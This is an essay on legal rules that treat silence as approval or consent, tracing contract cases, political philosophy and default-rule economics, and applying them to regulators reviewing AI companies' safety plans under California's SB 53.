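# When silence counts as acceptance: deemed approval and deemed consent in law, and their use for AI safety plans

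## What it means for silence to count as acceptance

Deemed approval and deemed consent are legal rules that treat silence as a yes. Deemed approval applies to public authorities. If a regulator misses its deadline for answering an application, the applicant may go ahead as though the regulator had approved it. Under deemed consent, a private person, company or state that does not object in time counts as having agreed. Both are default rules, which set the outcome when the party entitled to decide does nothing. There is always some default, and very often it is that nothing changes. The question of whether silence should count as acceptance now arises for artificial intelligence because governments have begun to require the largest AI companies to write down how they will keep their models from causing disasters.

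Suppose a company that trains such models files its AI safety plan on 1 March with a regulator that has 60 days to answer. The plan is a written account of how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The company hopes to release a new model in May. By the deadline, 30 April, the regulator has neither replied nor asked for more information. Its staff may have read the plan and found nothing wrong with it, or nobody may have opened the file. The company cannot tell which, and what it may do on 1 May depends on the legal effect the rule gives to the regulator's silence.

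Under express approval, the company may start the activity only after the regulator has said yes. If the regulator delays, a court may be willing to order it to decide, but the company must still wait for the decision. The delay burdens the company and whoever would have used the model.

Under deemed approval, the regulator's silence past the deadline has the legal effect of an approval, and the company may go ahead with the release. A plan that nobody has read then has the same legal status as one that engineers reviewed line by line. To stop the release, the regulator needs some other power. The European Union's AI Act has a rule of this kind for plans to test certain AI systems in real-world conditions, though national law can displace it.

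Under deemed refusal, the same silence legally counts as a refusal. The company must still hold its model back, as it would under a rule requiring express approval, but it now has a decision it can appeal. However, a refusal by silence comes without reasons for the company to argue against.

The last possibility is publication with no approval step. The company posts its plan on its website, and the regulator's silence has no legal effect because nobody asked the regulator for a decision. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) takes this approach. It requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a plan, and the section that creates this duty contains no step at which an official accepts or rejects the plan. The developer may publish its report on a new model on the day it releases the model. The law relies on liability instead of approval. A developer that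 fails to follow its own plan, or makes materially false or misleading statements about whether it does, faces a civil penalty that the state's Attorney General enforces.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), contrasts these website reports with disclosure under the EU AI Act, which goes directly to regulators. But sending a document to an authority does not by itself create an approval step. Large developers in California also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The provision has no step for the Office to approve the summary or the schedule, so if the Office never replies, it has neither accepted nor refused them.

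The California statute calls an AI safety plan a "frontier AI framework" (the European term is a safety and security framework) and defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The plan must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the mitigations that follow,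 the use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

The same statute defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Only a "large" frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must publish a plan.

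### Who is silent

Lawyers use the word "silence" for at least four situations. A rule that does little harm in one can be harsh in another, depending on who is silent and what that party could lose.

A regulator that misses its deadline under deemed approval loses the power to refuse permission before the activity begins. It held that power on behalf of the patients, neighbours or users whom a bad product might hurt. They bear most of the loss, although they missed no deadline and their own agreement played no part. A public body can also lose something of its own through silence, but usually when it is buying something rather than licensing it. *Acceptance by silence*, part of VITA's procurement manual for Virginia's state agencies, warns that an agency's silence can amount to accepting a supplier's offer where earlier dealings make it reasonable to expect the agency to speak up.

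When silence counts as a person's acceptance, that person can lose a right of their own. Samsung put an arbitration clause in the safety and warranty brochure for its Galaxy S4 phone. The clause sent disputes to a private arbitrator instead of the courts, and Samsung argued that a buyer who had not opted out had agreed to it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument because under California law the buyer's inaction did not count as accepting an offer (Global Arbitration News, *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit Rejects Effort to Compel*, 2017). It repeated the rule in a dispute about another Samsung phone (Ninth Circuit, 2019). Samsung wanted an opt-out rule, which binds people unless they object, rather than an opt-in rule, which binds them only if they agree.

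The silent party may also be a member of a group, such as one creditor among hundreds or one state among the parties to a treaty. The group will reach a decision whether or not this member takes part, so a member who stays silent loses a say in the decision, as well as anything the decision takes from them. The clearest examples come from bankruptcy. In *Durgin v. Kaplan* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a creditor who does not clearly choose cash when a plan is confirmed counts as having accepted stock.

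A company that does not sign a voluntary code written by a government or industry body ordinarily loses only any advantages the code gives signatories. A rule that treated the company as having signed would take away its freedom to stay out. Such a rule would also rest on a guess about what the silence means, since the company may have refused, may still be negotiating, or may never have considered the code.

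### The contract rule and its exceptions

Contract law is the starting point for the phone buyer and the company that has not signed, and under it silence is ordinarily not acceptance. The standard English authority is *Felthouse v Bindley*, decided by the Court of Common Pleas in 1862. Paul Felthouse wanted to buy a horse from his nephew John. Paul thought they had agreed on £30, while John thought the price was 30 guineas (£31 10s), so Paul wrote to offer £30 15s and added, "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine". John did not reply, but he told Bindley, the auctioneer selling his stock, to keep the horse back. Bindley sold it by mistake, and Paul sued him.

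Australian Contract Law's *Felthouse v Bindley* explains that the uncle's suit could succeed only if he already owned the horse on the day of the auction. He won at trial but lost before the full court. Justice Willes held that the uncle could not impose a sale on his nephew, John, just because John had not written back to refuse. Willes accepted that John wanted to sell, and John had told the auctioneer so, but the claim failed because he had not told his uncle. The English rule therefore protects unwilling people from pushy offers, but it also leaves a willing person who keeps quiet without a contract.

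International sales law has the same rule in writing. Article 18(1) of the UN convention on contracts for the sale of goods, reproduced by CISG-online in *Art. 18 CISG*, provides that "[s]ilence or inactivity does not in itself amount to acceptance." Schlechtriem (1998), in *English Commentary on the UN Convention on the International Sale of Goods*, takes "in itself" to mean that silence can express assent when something else accompanies it, but that a statement in the offer that silence will count is not enough. Under Article 18(2), an acceptance has no effect unless it arrives within the time the offeror fixed or, if none was fixed, within a reasonable time. An unanswered offer therefore lapses, which makes the ordinary default in contract law close to what regulators would call a deemed refusal.

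American law spells out the exceptions. Section 69 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a scholarly codification that US courts often follow, has three, which Open Textbooks for Hong Kong paraphrases in *Exceptions* (2016):

- The silent party takes the benefit of services that it could have turned down and had reason to know were not free. A carpenter offers to mend your porch, you say nothing while he does it, and you owe him his usual fee.
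- The offer states that silence will do, and the silent party means to accept. A friend whose car is in your garage writes that she will take your silence as a yes to $4,000, and you stay silent because you want the car.
- Earlier dealings make it reasonable to expect a refusal if there is going to be one. A whip maker that has paid for several consignments of eelskins keeps the next one for months without a word.

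Some states recognize no grounds beyond these three. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Acceptance; when silence is acceptance* (1991), a model jury instruction, lists the same three grounds and treats silence as acceptance "only if" one of them applies. California's current instruction, the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 310. Contract Formation* (2026), is looser. It requires the plaintiff to prove that both sides understood silence to mean acceptance.

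The eelskin example comes from *Hobbs v. Massasoit Whip Co*, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided in 1893. Justice Holmes was uneasy about the jury instruction because, on its own, it might suggest that a stranger can make anyone a buyer by sending them goods. The instruction was acceptable because Hobbs had sent skins in the same way four or five times before, and the company had accepted and paid for them. That course of dealing gave the company a duty to act when the new skins arrived, so keeping them in silence for an unreasonable time could amount to acceptance, whatever the company privately thought.

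The example of the car in the garage is harder to reconcile with the English case. Paul Felthouse had said that silence would do, and his nephew intended him to have the horse, so the second exception would seem to give Felthouse a contract. Williston, in *Silent Inaction With Intent To Accept*, points out that silence has many possible causes and remains ambiguous even when the offeror has said how they will read it. Under the second exception, whether there is a contract depends on an intention that only the silent party knows at the time. The offeror cannot safely rely on the exception, so it is a poor tool for anyone who needs to know on 1 May whether a release is lawful.

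Less of this carries over to the regulator than one might expect. Willes objected that an uncle has no authority to make his nephew write letters, but a legislature does have authority over its own agency and can attach an effect to a missed deadline in advance. Under such a statute, however, approval no longer depends on agreement. Holmes asked what the sender of the skins could fairly conclude from the whip company's conduct, whereas deemed approval applies even if everyone involved knows that nobody read the file.

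### The parts of a deemed-acceptance rule

In any setting, a rule that treats silence as acceptance needs six parts: notice, a review deadline, a check that the submission is complete, a way to object, a stated effect of silence, and a power to revoke the acceptance later.

Notice comes first because silence about something a person has never heard of does not show that they accept it. Under section 19 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook reprints in *Assent*, a failure to act can show assent only if the party knows, or has reason to know, that the other side may infer assent from it. Delivery alone may not be enough. In the First Circuit's *McGurn v. Bell Microproducts, Inc* (2002), a new employee received an offer letter that promised severance worth $120,000 if the company dismissed him without cause in his first twelve months. He crossed out "twelve", wrote "twenty four", initialled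 the change and returned the letter without mentioning it. The company filed the letter and dismissed him after thirteen months. The trial judge awarded him the money, reasoning that a sophisticated employer who does not read a returned letter takes the risk. The appeals court set the award aside because silence could bind the company only if it knew or had reason to know of the change and had a reasonable opportunity to reject it, and the relevant facts were in dispute. The court distinguished an older case in which a cover letter had pointed out the added term.

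An update that changes one threshold on page 80 of a long safety plan would raise the same problem. California's statute requires something like the cover letter. A developer that materially modifies its plan must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

The review clock is the period within which an authority must answer, together with the rules for when that period starts, stops and runs out. Those rules can matter more than the number of days. If the 60 days in the example run from filing, they end on 30 April. If they run from the day the regulator declares the file complete, say 20 March, they end on 19 May. A question from the regulator on day 50 may pause the clock until the company answers, restart it from zero, or have no effect.

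A completeness check determines whether a filing contains every required part before anyone judges its quality. Without one, a developer could write one sentence under each of California's ten headings and wait for the deadline to pass. But if the check has no time limit, a regulator could keep asking for more documents so that the review period never starts.

The effort needed to object depends on the means of objecting. A private person needs a form, an address and perhaps a stamp. Holmes included the trouble and expense of writing back in what one stranger may not impose on another. A regulator may be able to stop the deadline from running with a one-line objection, or it may have to support the objection with findings that a court would uphold. Preparing those findings takes staff, and an agency may miss the deadline simply because it is understaffed.

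Under the narrowest rule, a regulator's missed deadline only lifts the ban on starting work. A wider rule would also treat the plan as adequate, so the developer could later cite the unanswered filing as a defence if sued over an accident. Drafters who write only that a plan "shall be deemed approved" leave the courts to decide which rule applies.

Finally, rules differ on when the regulator can revoke a deemed approval. If it does not read the plan until July and then finds a serious flaw, it may be able to withdraw the approval as freely as it could have refused it in April, or only on proof of new facts, or not at all. An easy power to revoke makes a missed deadline less dangerous but the developer's permission less secure. Revocation also works only if the developer can undo what it did under the approval. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot retrieve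 the copies once it has released the weights for anyone to download.

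## Philosophers on when silence is consent

Contract law usually does not treat silence as acceptance. Political philosophers have been more inclined to treat it as consent, because many of them wanted to base government on the consent of the governed, and hardly any of the governed had ever expressly consented.

John Locke (1690), in his *Second Treatise of Government*, starts from the claim that people are by nature free and that only their own consent can place them under a political power. A father cannot consent for his son, so a founding agreement among ancestors does not bind their descendants. Few people ever consent in words, so Locke relies on tacit consent. He holds that anyone who has possessions in a country, or enjoys any part of it, thereby consents to obey its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts. Owning land counts as consent, as does taking lodgings for a week, "barely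 travelling freely on the highway", or, by the end of the passage, simply being inside the territory.

Locke thought tacit consent had weaker effects than an express promise. A landowner who has given only tacit consent may sell the land, leave and join another country, but someone who has expressly joined a commonwealth ordinarily remains its subject for life. Foreigners can live their whole lives under a government, and owe it obedience, without becoming members of the society.

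Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, replied that staying in a country can express consent only if the resident believes he has a choice in the matter. Most people don't believe this, because they think they owe allegiance by birth. Hume argued that many also have no free choice to leave, such as a poor peasant or artisan who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. He compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would have to "leap into the ocean, and perish" to get away. The man does not consent to the captain's authority by staying on board.

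Hume called consent the best and most sacred foundation of government, but he thought it was rare and that people mistook acquiescence for it. The closest thing to tacit consent, he thought, was a foreigner settling in a country whose laws he already knew. At the Revolution of 1688, he notes, the majority of a body of seven hundred decided the succession for nearly ten million people. Most of them probably acquiesced willingly, but they had no say in the decision.

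### Simmons's board meeting

The American philosopher A. John Simmons turned doubts like these into a test, which he published in a 1976 article and restated in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). Simmons writes that to consent is to give someone else a special right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act, and to take on an obligation not to interfere. Consent has to be intentional, knowing and voluntary, but it need not involve words.

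In his example, Chairman Jones closes a company's board meeting by announcing that next week's compulsory meeting will be on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of the usual Thursday. "Any objections?" he asks. The members sit in silence. They have now given Jones a right he did not have before, to move the meeting, and they have an obligation to turn up on Tuesday. Their consent binds them as firmly as if they had shouted "aye". It does so because the meeting satisfies five conditions:

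1. The members know that the situation calls for them to consent or dissent. They are awake and heard what Jones said.
2. They have a definite period of reasonable length in which objections are clearly in order, and they know how to object.
3. They can tell when that period ends.
4. The means of objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the objector.

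Without the conditions about knowledge and timing, a member's silence might only mean that they had misunderstood what was happening or thought they had more time to answer. The other two conditions exclude members who understood but could not object, or did not dare to. If the board's traditions required an objector to turn a perfect back handspring, most members would stay silent whatever they thought. Their silence would not be consent either if Jones were also the local magistrate and had every objector dismissed and imprisoned. But a member who is merely nervous of Jones, or who fears losing a lift to the station, still consents by staying silent.

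Simmons admits that the condition about harmful consequences is open to dispute. One could say that a terrified member does consent, but that the consent is not binding. He thinks the choice matters little, since the member has no obligation either way.

Residence in a country fails this test because states do not ask their residents whether they consent. Simmons finds a better version in Plato's *Crito*, where the Laws of Athens tell Socrates that any adult who dislikes the city may leave with his property, and that whoever stays has agreed to obey. A modern state could make the same offer and even pay the fares of the poor. Simmons still doubts that staying would then count as consent, because most people value home, family and friends most and cannot take them along.

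He thinks Locke confused two kinds of act. Some acts are signs of consent, which express an intention to consent. Others only "imply consent", sometimes in the sense that they create the same obligation for a different reason. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions, though they never agreed to, because it would be unfair to play and then ignore them. People who use a country's roads and police may owe it obedience for a similar reason, but that obligation would rest on fairness or gratitude rather than consent. Consent also differs from approval. The nephew in the English case about the horse liked the proposal but never consented to it, and people can consent to proposals they detest.

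Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends Locke against the charge of confusion. He reads tacit consent as a lawyer might, as a reasonable presumption that someone has actually consented, which contrary evidence can rebut. On this reading, a deemed-consent rule that ignores proof that the silent person never got the letter would go further than Locke does.

### A creditor who ignores a ballot

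Suppose a bankrupt company owes a small supplier $300. It sends the supplier a ballot, due back in four weeks, on its repayment plan. The plan contains a third-party release, a clause by which creditors give up claims against someone other than the company, here its former directors. According to the ballot, any creditor who does not tick a box and return the form has agreed to the release.

Simmons's test at least applies to this kind of case, because the supplier's claim against the directors is the supplier's to give up. Several of the conditions seem easy to satisfy. The form has a printed deadline, returning it takes only a tick and a stamp, and there is no criminal penalty for doing so. The cost of objecting would become a problem if creditors who opted out received a much smaller payment, but suppose that they do not.

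The difficulty is that the supplier may not have known their silence would count as consent. They may have read the ballot and decided that a lawsuit was not worth the trouble, but they may also have thrown the envelope away unopened or assumed that the ballot concerned only repayment. The company receives no reply in any of these cases, so it cannot tell which creditors consented.

In *Unintentional Consent*, Edward argues that Simmons demands too much awareness. He imagines a board member who daydreams through Jones's announcement. His colleagues would think it quite normal to tell him later that he consented by not objecting and has to come. Edward suggests asking whether the person is responsible for giving the sign of consent, whatever they intended. On this test, the daydreamer's silence counts as consent because he could have listened.

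By this standard, a supplier who throws away a clear notice might have consented. But listening at meetings is part of a board member's job, whereas a supplier has not agreed to read everything a bankrupt customer's lawyers send, which weakens the comparison. Edward's argument is strongest when someone joined the board on the explicit terms that silence after a clear call for objections would count as consent, and the supplier's invoice is unlikely to contain such a term.

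A creditor who reads the ballot and then throws it away may know the effect of their silence without particularly intending it. The philosopher Joseph Raz defined consent by what people believe their behaviour will do. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, an online note, gives his example of a park with a notice that everyone who enters must keep certain rules. Visitors usually go in to enjoy themselves, not to take on obligations. Raz's approach would make it easier to say that a creditor who understood the ballot had consented, but not that a creditor who never opened the envelope had.

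A majority vote can still settle the separate question of how much the creditors should be paid. Locke defended majority rule by arguing that illness and business will always keep some people away from an assembly, so a body that needed everyone's agreement could hardly act. That is a reason to let the other creditors decide without the absent one, and it does not require pretending that the absent creditor voted yes.

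### A regulator that misses its deadline

The regulator with 60 days to answer a company's AI safety plan does better on Simmons's test than the supplier. It knows the statute and its deadline. Objecting is easy enough unless the statute demands detailed findings, and the possible consequences, such as an angry company or a lawsuit, are unpleasant but not severe. The weak point is again awareness, because the agency's head may know that files arrive every week but not that nobody has opened this one.

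But even a perfect score would not make the regulator's silence consent in Simmons's sense. The supplier gives up its own claim, but the regulator's power over the release is not its own, because a statute grants that power for a purpose.

Locke also describes the legislature of an established government as having "only a fiduciary power to act for certain ends", meaning one held in trust for other people, and says that the executive acts under a trust as well. He argues that the people may judge whether their trustee or deputy has acted well, because they appointed him. An agency that licenses AI models holds the same kind of power one step further from the people, because the legislature appointed it.

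Private people do not have to justify their consent. The supplier may release the directors out of friendship or boredom with the form. A regulator is not allowed to approve a safety plan because its staff like the company, and it should be able to explain how the plan meets the legal standard. Locke wanted one rule for everyone, whether rich or poor, court favourite or ploughman. It is hard to check that officials are applying one rule if they give no reasons, and they give none when a plan is approved because a deadline passed without a response.

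A creditor's consent and an official's approval can therefore be invalid or improper for different reasons. A creditor's consent is invalid if they were deceived or threatened, and they should then keep their claim. An official's approval can be informed and willing but still improper, because the statute did not allow it or the official ignored the evidence. An approval can also be proper even if the official privately regrets it. The legitimacy of a public decision depends mostly on whether the law authorised it and whether somebody can be held to account for it, rather than on whether the regulator "really consented".

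A good reply to this is that a legislature may lawfully decide what its agency's silence will mean. If the statute lets a release go ahead unless the agency objects in time, the permission comes from the statute. The agency had a power to stop the release and did not use it, and no one has to pretend that it agreed.

This reply seems right, and it may also help with Locke's worry about favourites at court. The same deadline applies to every company, whereas an agency that can delay a decision indefinitely can favour one firm by answering its rivals late. But the reply works best for a narrow rule under which silence only lifts the ban on release. Locke also held that a legislature may not hand its power to make laws to anyone else. If silence made the company's own document the legal standard for adequate safety, the company would come close to writing its own law, possibly without anyone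 in government having read it.

Accountability is harder to preserve under deemed approval. After an accident, the regulator can say that the statute permitted the release, and the legislature can say that it relied on the regulator to object. Under express approval, at least one official must sign a decision on the particular plan.

### People who bear the risk

Most of the people whom the model might hurt do not know that the company filed a plan on 1 March. Unless the statute gives them a way to object, they also have no period in which to do so. Their silence therefore fails nearly every condition on Simmons's list. Someone who dislikes a nearby factory can in theory move house, though Simmons would take the hardship of moving seriously. Moving would not protect anyone from a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, so the people at risk are in a position fairly close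 to that of Hume's passenger.

A public comment period would fix part of this by telling people who follow such matters that a plan exists and giving them a date by which to object. But a board member who objects at Jones's meeting withholds a right from him. A member of the public who writes to the agency has no such power, because the agency may still accept the plan or let its own deadline pass without acting on the objection.

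Could the agency, or the legislature behind it, have consented on the public's behalf? Simmons doubts the usual argument that people consent to a political system by voting in it, because the average voter probably doesn't intend to consent to anything. He also reprints Jeremy Bentham's reply to an English judge who had said that the country obeyed only laws made with the "virtual consent" of the whole kingdom. In Bentham's joke, a ruler of Morocco tells his people that they too have virtually consented to all their laws, because he made the laws as their virtual representative.

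An elected legislature has a much better claim to represent people than Bentham's ruler, but its authority to decide for them, including those who object, is not the same as their consent. It needs some such authority, because nobody could license a power station if everyone exposed to the risk had a veto. The public does not consent under express approval either, but someone whose job was to consider the public's safety has made a decision about the plan. Under deemed approval, the legislature has decided about safety plans in general, before seeing any of them, and possibly no one has decided about a particular plan. The public cannot tell from the rule's lawfulness whether the general decision was a good one, or who will notice if that plan is an exception.

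Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, proposes that authority might not require actual consent. Everyone agrees that some consent, such as consent under threat, does not count, and Estlund asks why a refusal should always count. In his example, a flight attendant who is helping the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe would be wrong to refuse. If he does refuse, Estlund thinks that the refusal is void and that she has the same authority over him as if he had agreed, which he calls "normative consent". She keeps this authority even when she makes small mistakes. If she sends Joe for bandages and he correctly thinks that they should find fresh water first, he normally still has to fetch the bandages.

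A defender of deemed approval could borrow the idea and argue that people ought to accept a sensible licensing system, including its deadlines, so it does not matter that they never agreed to it. But silence would then contribute nothing to the argument. Someone who repeatedly objected to the regulator would be in the same position as someone who had never heard of the plan. The defender would have to show that people have a duty to accept the system, and the flight attendant's case is a poor model for that. Her authority depends partly on her training and on her being well placed to help, whereas a missed deadline may mean that nobody with any training has looked at the plan.

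Edmundson (2011) doubts that the theory works even for ordinary political authority. He argues that such theories share too few of the virtues of real, willing consent to show that people must obey the state. Estlund himself limits the idea, accepting that if someone asks to touch you and you wrongly refuse, they normally still may not touch you. Exposing people to a risk of injury seems closer to touching them than to giving Joe an order, so the flight attendant example does little to justify a company's release of a risky model.

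## Economic models of defaults and deadlines

Economists usually judge a default rule by how people will behave if silence means yes, and by how much harm a mistaken yes causes. Much of the theory comes from work on contracts, where courts have to fill gaps the parties left.

A court can fill a gap in a contract with whatever term most parties would have wanted, which saves them the trouble of writing it down. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that a court should sometimes choose a term that at least one party dislikes, which they called a penalty default. That party then has a reason to propose a different term, and the other side learns something from the proposal.

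One of their examples is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to the engineers who were to make a new one. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, because nobody had told him that the mill would stand idle without the shaft. Under this rule, a miller who stands to lose an unusual amount has a reason to say so when he hands over the shaft. The carrier can then hurry, or charge more for the risk. If carriers had to pay for every loss, the miller could keep quiet and still be compensated.

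The argument depends on the miller knowing more about the loss than the carrier does, knowing the rule, and being able to speak up easily. It also depends on him benefiting from speaking up, which he may not. A customer whose business is unusually risky may be paying an ordinary price because nobody knows about the risk, and may stay silent to keep that price.

### Which party each default presses

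When a regulator reviews an AI safety plan, the developer knows what its tests found and where the plan is weak, while the regulator knows what is in the filing and how far its review has progressed.

Under deemed refusal, a developer cannot release its model if the review stalls, so it has reason to file early, write clearly and hand over any test results that would settle the regulator's doubts. This fits Ayres and Gertner's theory of penalty defaults fairly well, since the developer has most of the information. But the miller in *Hadley v Baxendale* can protect himself by telling the carrier what he would lose from a delay, whereas the developer still needs an answer after it discloses. If the regulator has nobody to read the file, disclosing more will not get the developer a decision.

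Deemed approval pressures the regulator to act, because it loses its veto if it doesn't. That helps if the regulator is slow because it is indifferent or wants to avoid a hard decision. However, the developer gains from the regulator's silence, so it has little reason to volunteer a worrying test result late in the review period and some reason to file far more pages than necessary. A strict completeness check would make the developer disclose some of this information, but only what the drafters of the rules thought to ask for.

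The regulator also does not bear the consequences of its own silence as the miller does, so its staff feel the pressure only if they care about the people at risk or fear blame. They often seem to respond to it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, which concerns agencies that write rules, people rarely need to sue an agency if Congress has attached a penalty to a missed deadline, because the penalty spurs the agency to act.

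Congress can also penalize industry when an agency misses a deadline. The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984 set the Environmental Protection Agency at least 44 deadlines (Mastrodimos 2023). If the agency did not write treatment standards for certain wastes in time, the law banned companies from burying those wastes. Companies that might otherwise have tried to stall the standards then had a reason to want them finished.

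### When approval by silence beats refusal

A simple calculation shows when deemed approval does better than deemed refusal. Let g be the chance that an unanswered plan is adequate. Let B be the benefit to society when an adequate plan proceeds on time, and H the average harm when an inadequate one proceeds. If we count refusal as zero, deemed approval gains B with probability g and loses H with probability 1 − g. Its expected value is

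gB − (1 − g)H

and this is above zero only if

g / (1 − g) > H / B.

The left side is the odds that the plan is adequate. If g is 0.95, the odds are 19 to 1, so deemed approval is better as long as the harm is less than 19 times the benefit. This number and those that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI safety plans.

Suppose that releasing a model on time has a benefit, B, of $10 million, and that releasing it under an inadequate plan carries a 1% chance of an accident costing $10 billion. The expected harm, H, is then $100 million, ten times B. Deemed approval is worth $4.5 million per unanswered plan, so it is better than refusal.

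B includes gains to people other than the developer. Wu (2025) quotes a US appeals court's remark that delay can deprive "regulated entities, their competitors or the public of rights and economic opportunities". But B covers only the benefit of avoiding delay. If a developer can file again and release its model a month later, B is the benefit of having the model one month sooner. If the regulator can revoke a deemed approval quickly and the developer can withdraw the model, H is only the harm done before the withdrawal.

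Both quantities can favour the applicant in other fields. In the 1970s, people in Connecticut who had asked for a hearing on their social security claims waited an average of 212 days. The study behind ACUS's *Time Limits on Agency Actions* (1978) describes a court order that capped the delay and, once the limit had passed, gave claimants benefits until the agency decided. (ACUS is the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on procedure.) A few months of mistaken payments cost the government relatively little, while a disabled person with no income may need the money badly.

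The calculation also depends on which plans go unanswered. Suppose 950 of 1,000 plans are adequate, and the regulator fails to answer 10% of the adequate plans but 30% of the inadequate ones. Then 95 adequate and 15 inadequate plans go unanswered, so g falls to 95/110, or about 0.86, and the threshold falls to about 6.3. Harm in the example above was ten times the benefit, so refusal is now better, and deemed approval loses an average of $5 million per unanswered plan.

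A regulator may well be more likely to leave inadequate plans unanswered than adequate ones. An inadequate plan raises more questions, the staff may disagree about it, and its author may have made it hard to follow. But a regulator could reverse this pattern by skimming every filing in the first week and spending its time on the suspicious ones. If it left 30% of adequate plans and 10% of inadequate plans unanswered, silence would be good evidence that a plan was adequate.

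| How often the regulator leaves plans unanswered | Share of unanswered plans that are adequate | Deemed approval is better if harm is below |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often for adequate and inadequate plans | 95% | 19 times the benefit |
| 10% of adequate plans, 30% of inadequate ones | 86% | 6.3 times the benefit |
| 30% of adequate plans, 10% of inadequate ones | 98% | 57 times the benefit |

A legislature could therefore make deemed approval safer by paying for a quick first look at every file, even if it could not afford full reviews.

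For severe AI risks, H is probably the hardest number to estimate, because it depends mostly on rare accidents that have not happened yet. An error by a factor of ten would not be surprising. In the example, an error that large would be enough to determine the answer in any row of the table, since the harm would be either about equal to the benefit or 100 times as large.

### Flooding the regulator

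The calculation treats the set of filings as fixed. Companies decide what to file, however, and they know the default when they decide.

Suppose a regulator can review 20 plans before their deadlines pass. If 25 arrive, 5 (20%) go unreviewed, and if 100 arrive, 80 (80%) do. Four times as many plans therefore leave 16 times as many unreviewed. If 5% of the plans are inadequate and the regulator picks which ones to review at random, deemed approval would approve an average of 0.25 inadequate plans unread in the first case and 4 in the second. Deemed refusal would instead hold back about 5 adequate plans in the first case and 76 in the second.

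These figures assume that every file takes the same effort and that staffing doesn't grow with the number of filings. Application fees could pay for more reviewers, but hiring takes time. ACUS advised Congress to recognize that a sudden large increase in caseload may justify missing a statutory deadline. Under a deemed-approval rule with no exception for such an increase, the extra filings would be approved anyway.

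The default also affects a company's incentive to file. A company gains little from filing a hopeless plan under deemed refusal, but under deemed approval the plan could pass if a long queue keeps the regulator from reviewing it before the deadline. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) models this problem with a company that knows the quality of its product and a regulator that does not. If companies can profit from submitting products they know are poor, these submissions may overwhelm the regulator and make its errors worse.

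*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) uses earlier work by Tetenov to show when a company can expect to profit from seeking approval for a drug it knows is ineffective. Suppose a trial costs the company C and an approved drug earns it R. Running the trial is profitable on average if the chance of a mistaken approval is greater than C/R. In that case, nearly all approved drugs could be ineffective. The paper recommends setting the chance of a mistaken approval at roughly a quarter of C/R.

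Under deemed approval, an inadequate plan's chance of being approved is at least its chance of going unanswered, which was 30% in the example above. A developer would then profit, on average, from filing an inadequate plan unless filing cost more than 30% of the release's value. Large drug trials are expensive enough to deter some applicants who know their drugs are weak, but writing a plan probably isn't, unless the law also requires costly tests.

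This assumes that a developer who bluffs risks nothing except the cost of filing. But it might also face a lawsuit, a fine or a more suspicious regulator next time. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that even a profitable drug company has strong reasons to behave well in front of the regulator, because its profits depend on getting a stream of new products approved. Frontier developers may have similar reasons if they expect to file a plan for each new model.

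There are only a few frontier developers, so a flood of filings would more likely come from the same companies filing many times than from new applicants. Carpenter and Ezell point out that developers and others can change a model's risks by training it further or building new software around it, which makes it hard to say what counts as a new product. The regulator could soon have 100 filings if every such change needed a review. Requiring reviews for only a few changes would leave it time to read the filings, but it would miss some dangerous changes.

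### How agencies respond to deadlines

Agencies often miss their deadlines. ACUS found substantial noncompliance with every statutory time limit it studied, and according to Mastrodimos, US federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines. Officials often considered the fixed timetables they were given unrealistic, and ACUS thought that experience at several agencies supported this view. It generally preferred that agencies set their own deadlines, but accepted that statutory limits may suit some licensing cases, in which a late decision would deprive both the applicant and the public of a substantial benefit.

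In *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, Gersen and O'Connell (2008) assembled data on the deadlines that Congress and the courts impose on US agencies. They found that deadlines make agencies act only modestly faster. Deadlines also shift staff and money away from work that has no deadline. A regulator with 60 days to review each safety plan might meet its deadlines by neglecting its inspections of models already in use.

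Gersen and O'Connell also found that deadlines are associated with "interim final" rules, which depart from the usual procedure of publishing a proposed rule and inviting comments. They warn that deadlines can lower the quality of decisions, although they can also force a reluctant agency to do something useful. *Presidential Priorities, Congressional Control, and the Quality of Regulatory Analysis* supports part of this warning, reporting that statutory deadlines and directives from above reduce agencies' ability and incentive to do good economic analysis. Both works deal largely with rulemaking. Reviewing one company's plan is a narrower task, so the effects of deadlines could be smaller or larger there.

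An official who has read half of a plan by day 58 can approve it in a hurry, as researchers suspect has happened in some American drug reviews. This is tempting if she would probably have approved the plan anyway and if an express approval looks better on her record than a missed deadline. Because her approval is express, anyone who later counts the deemed approvals will miss the unfinished review.

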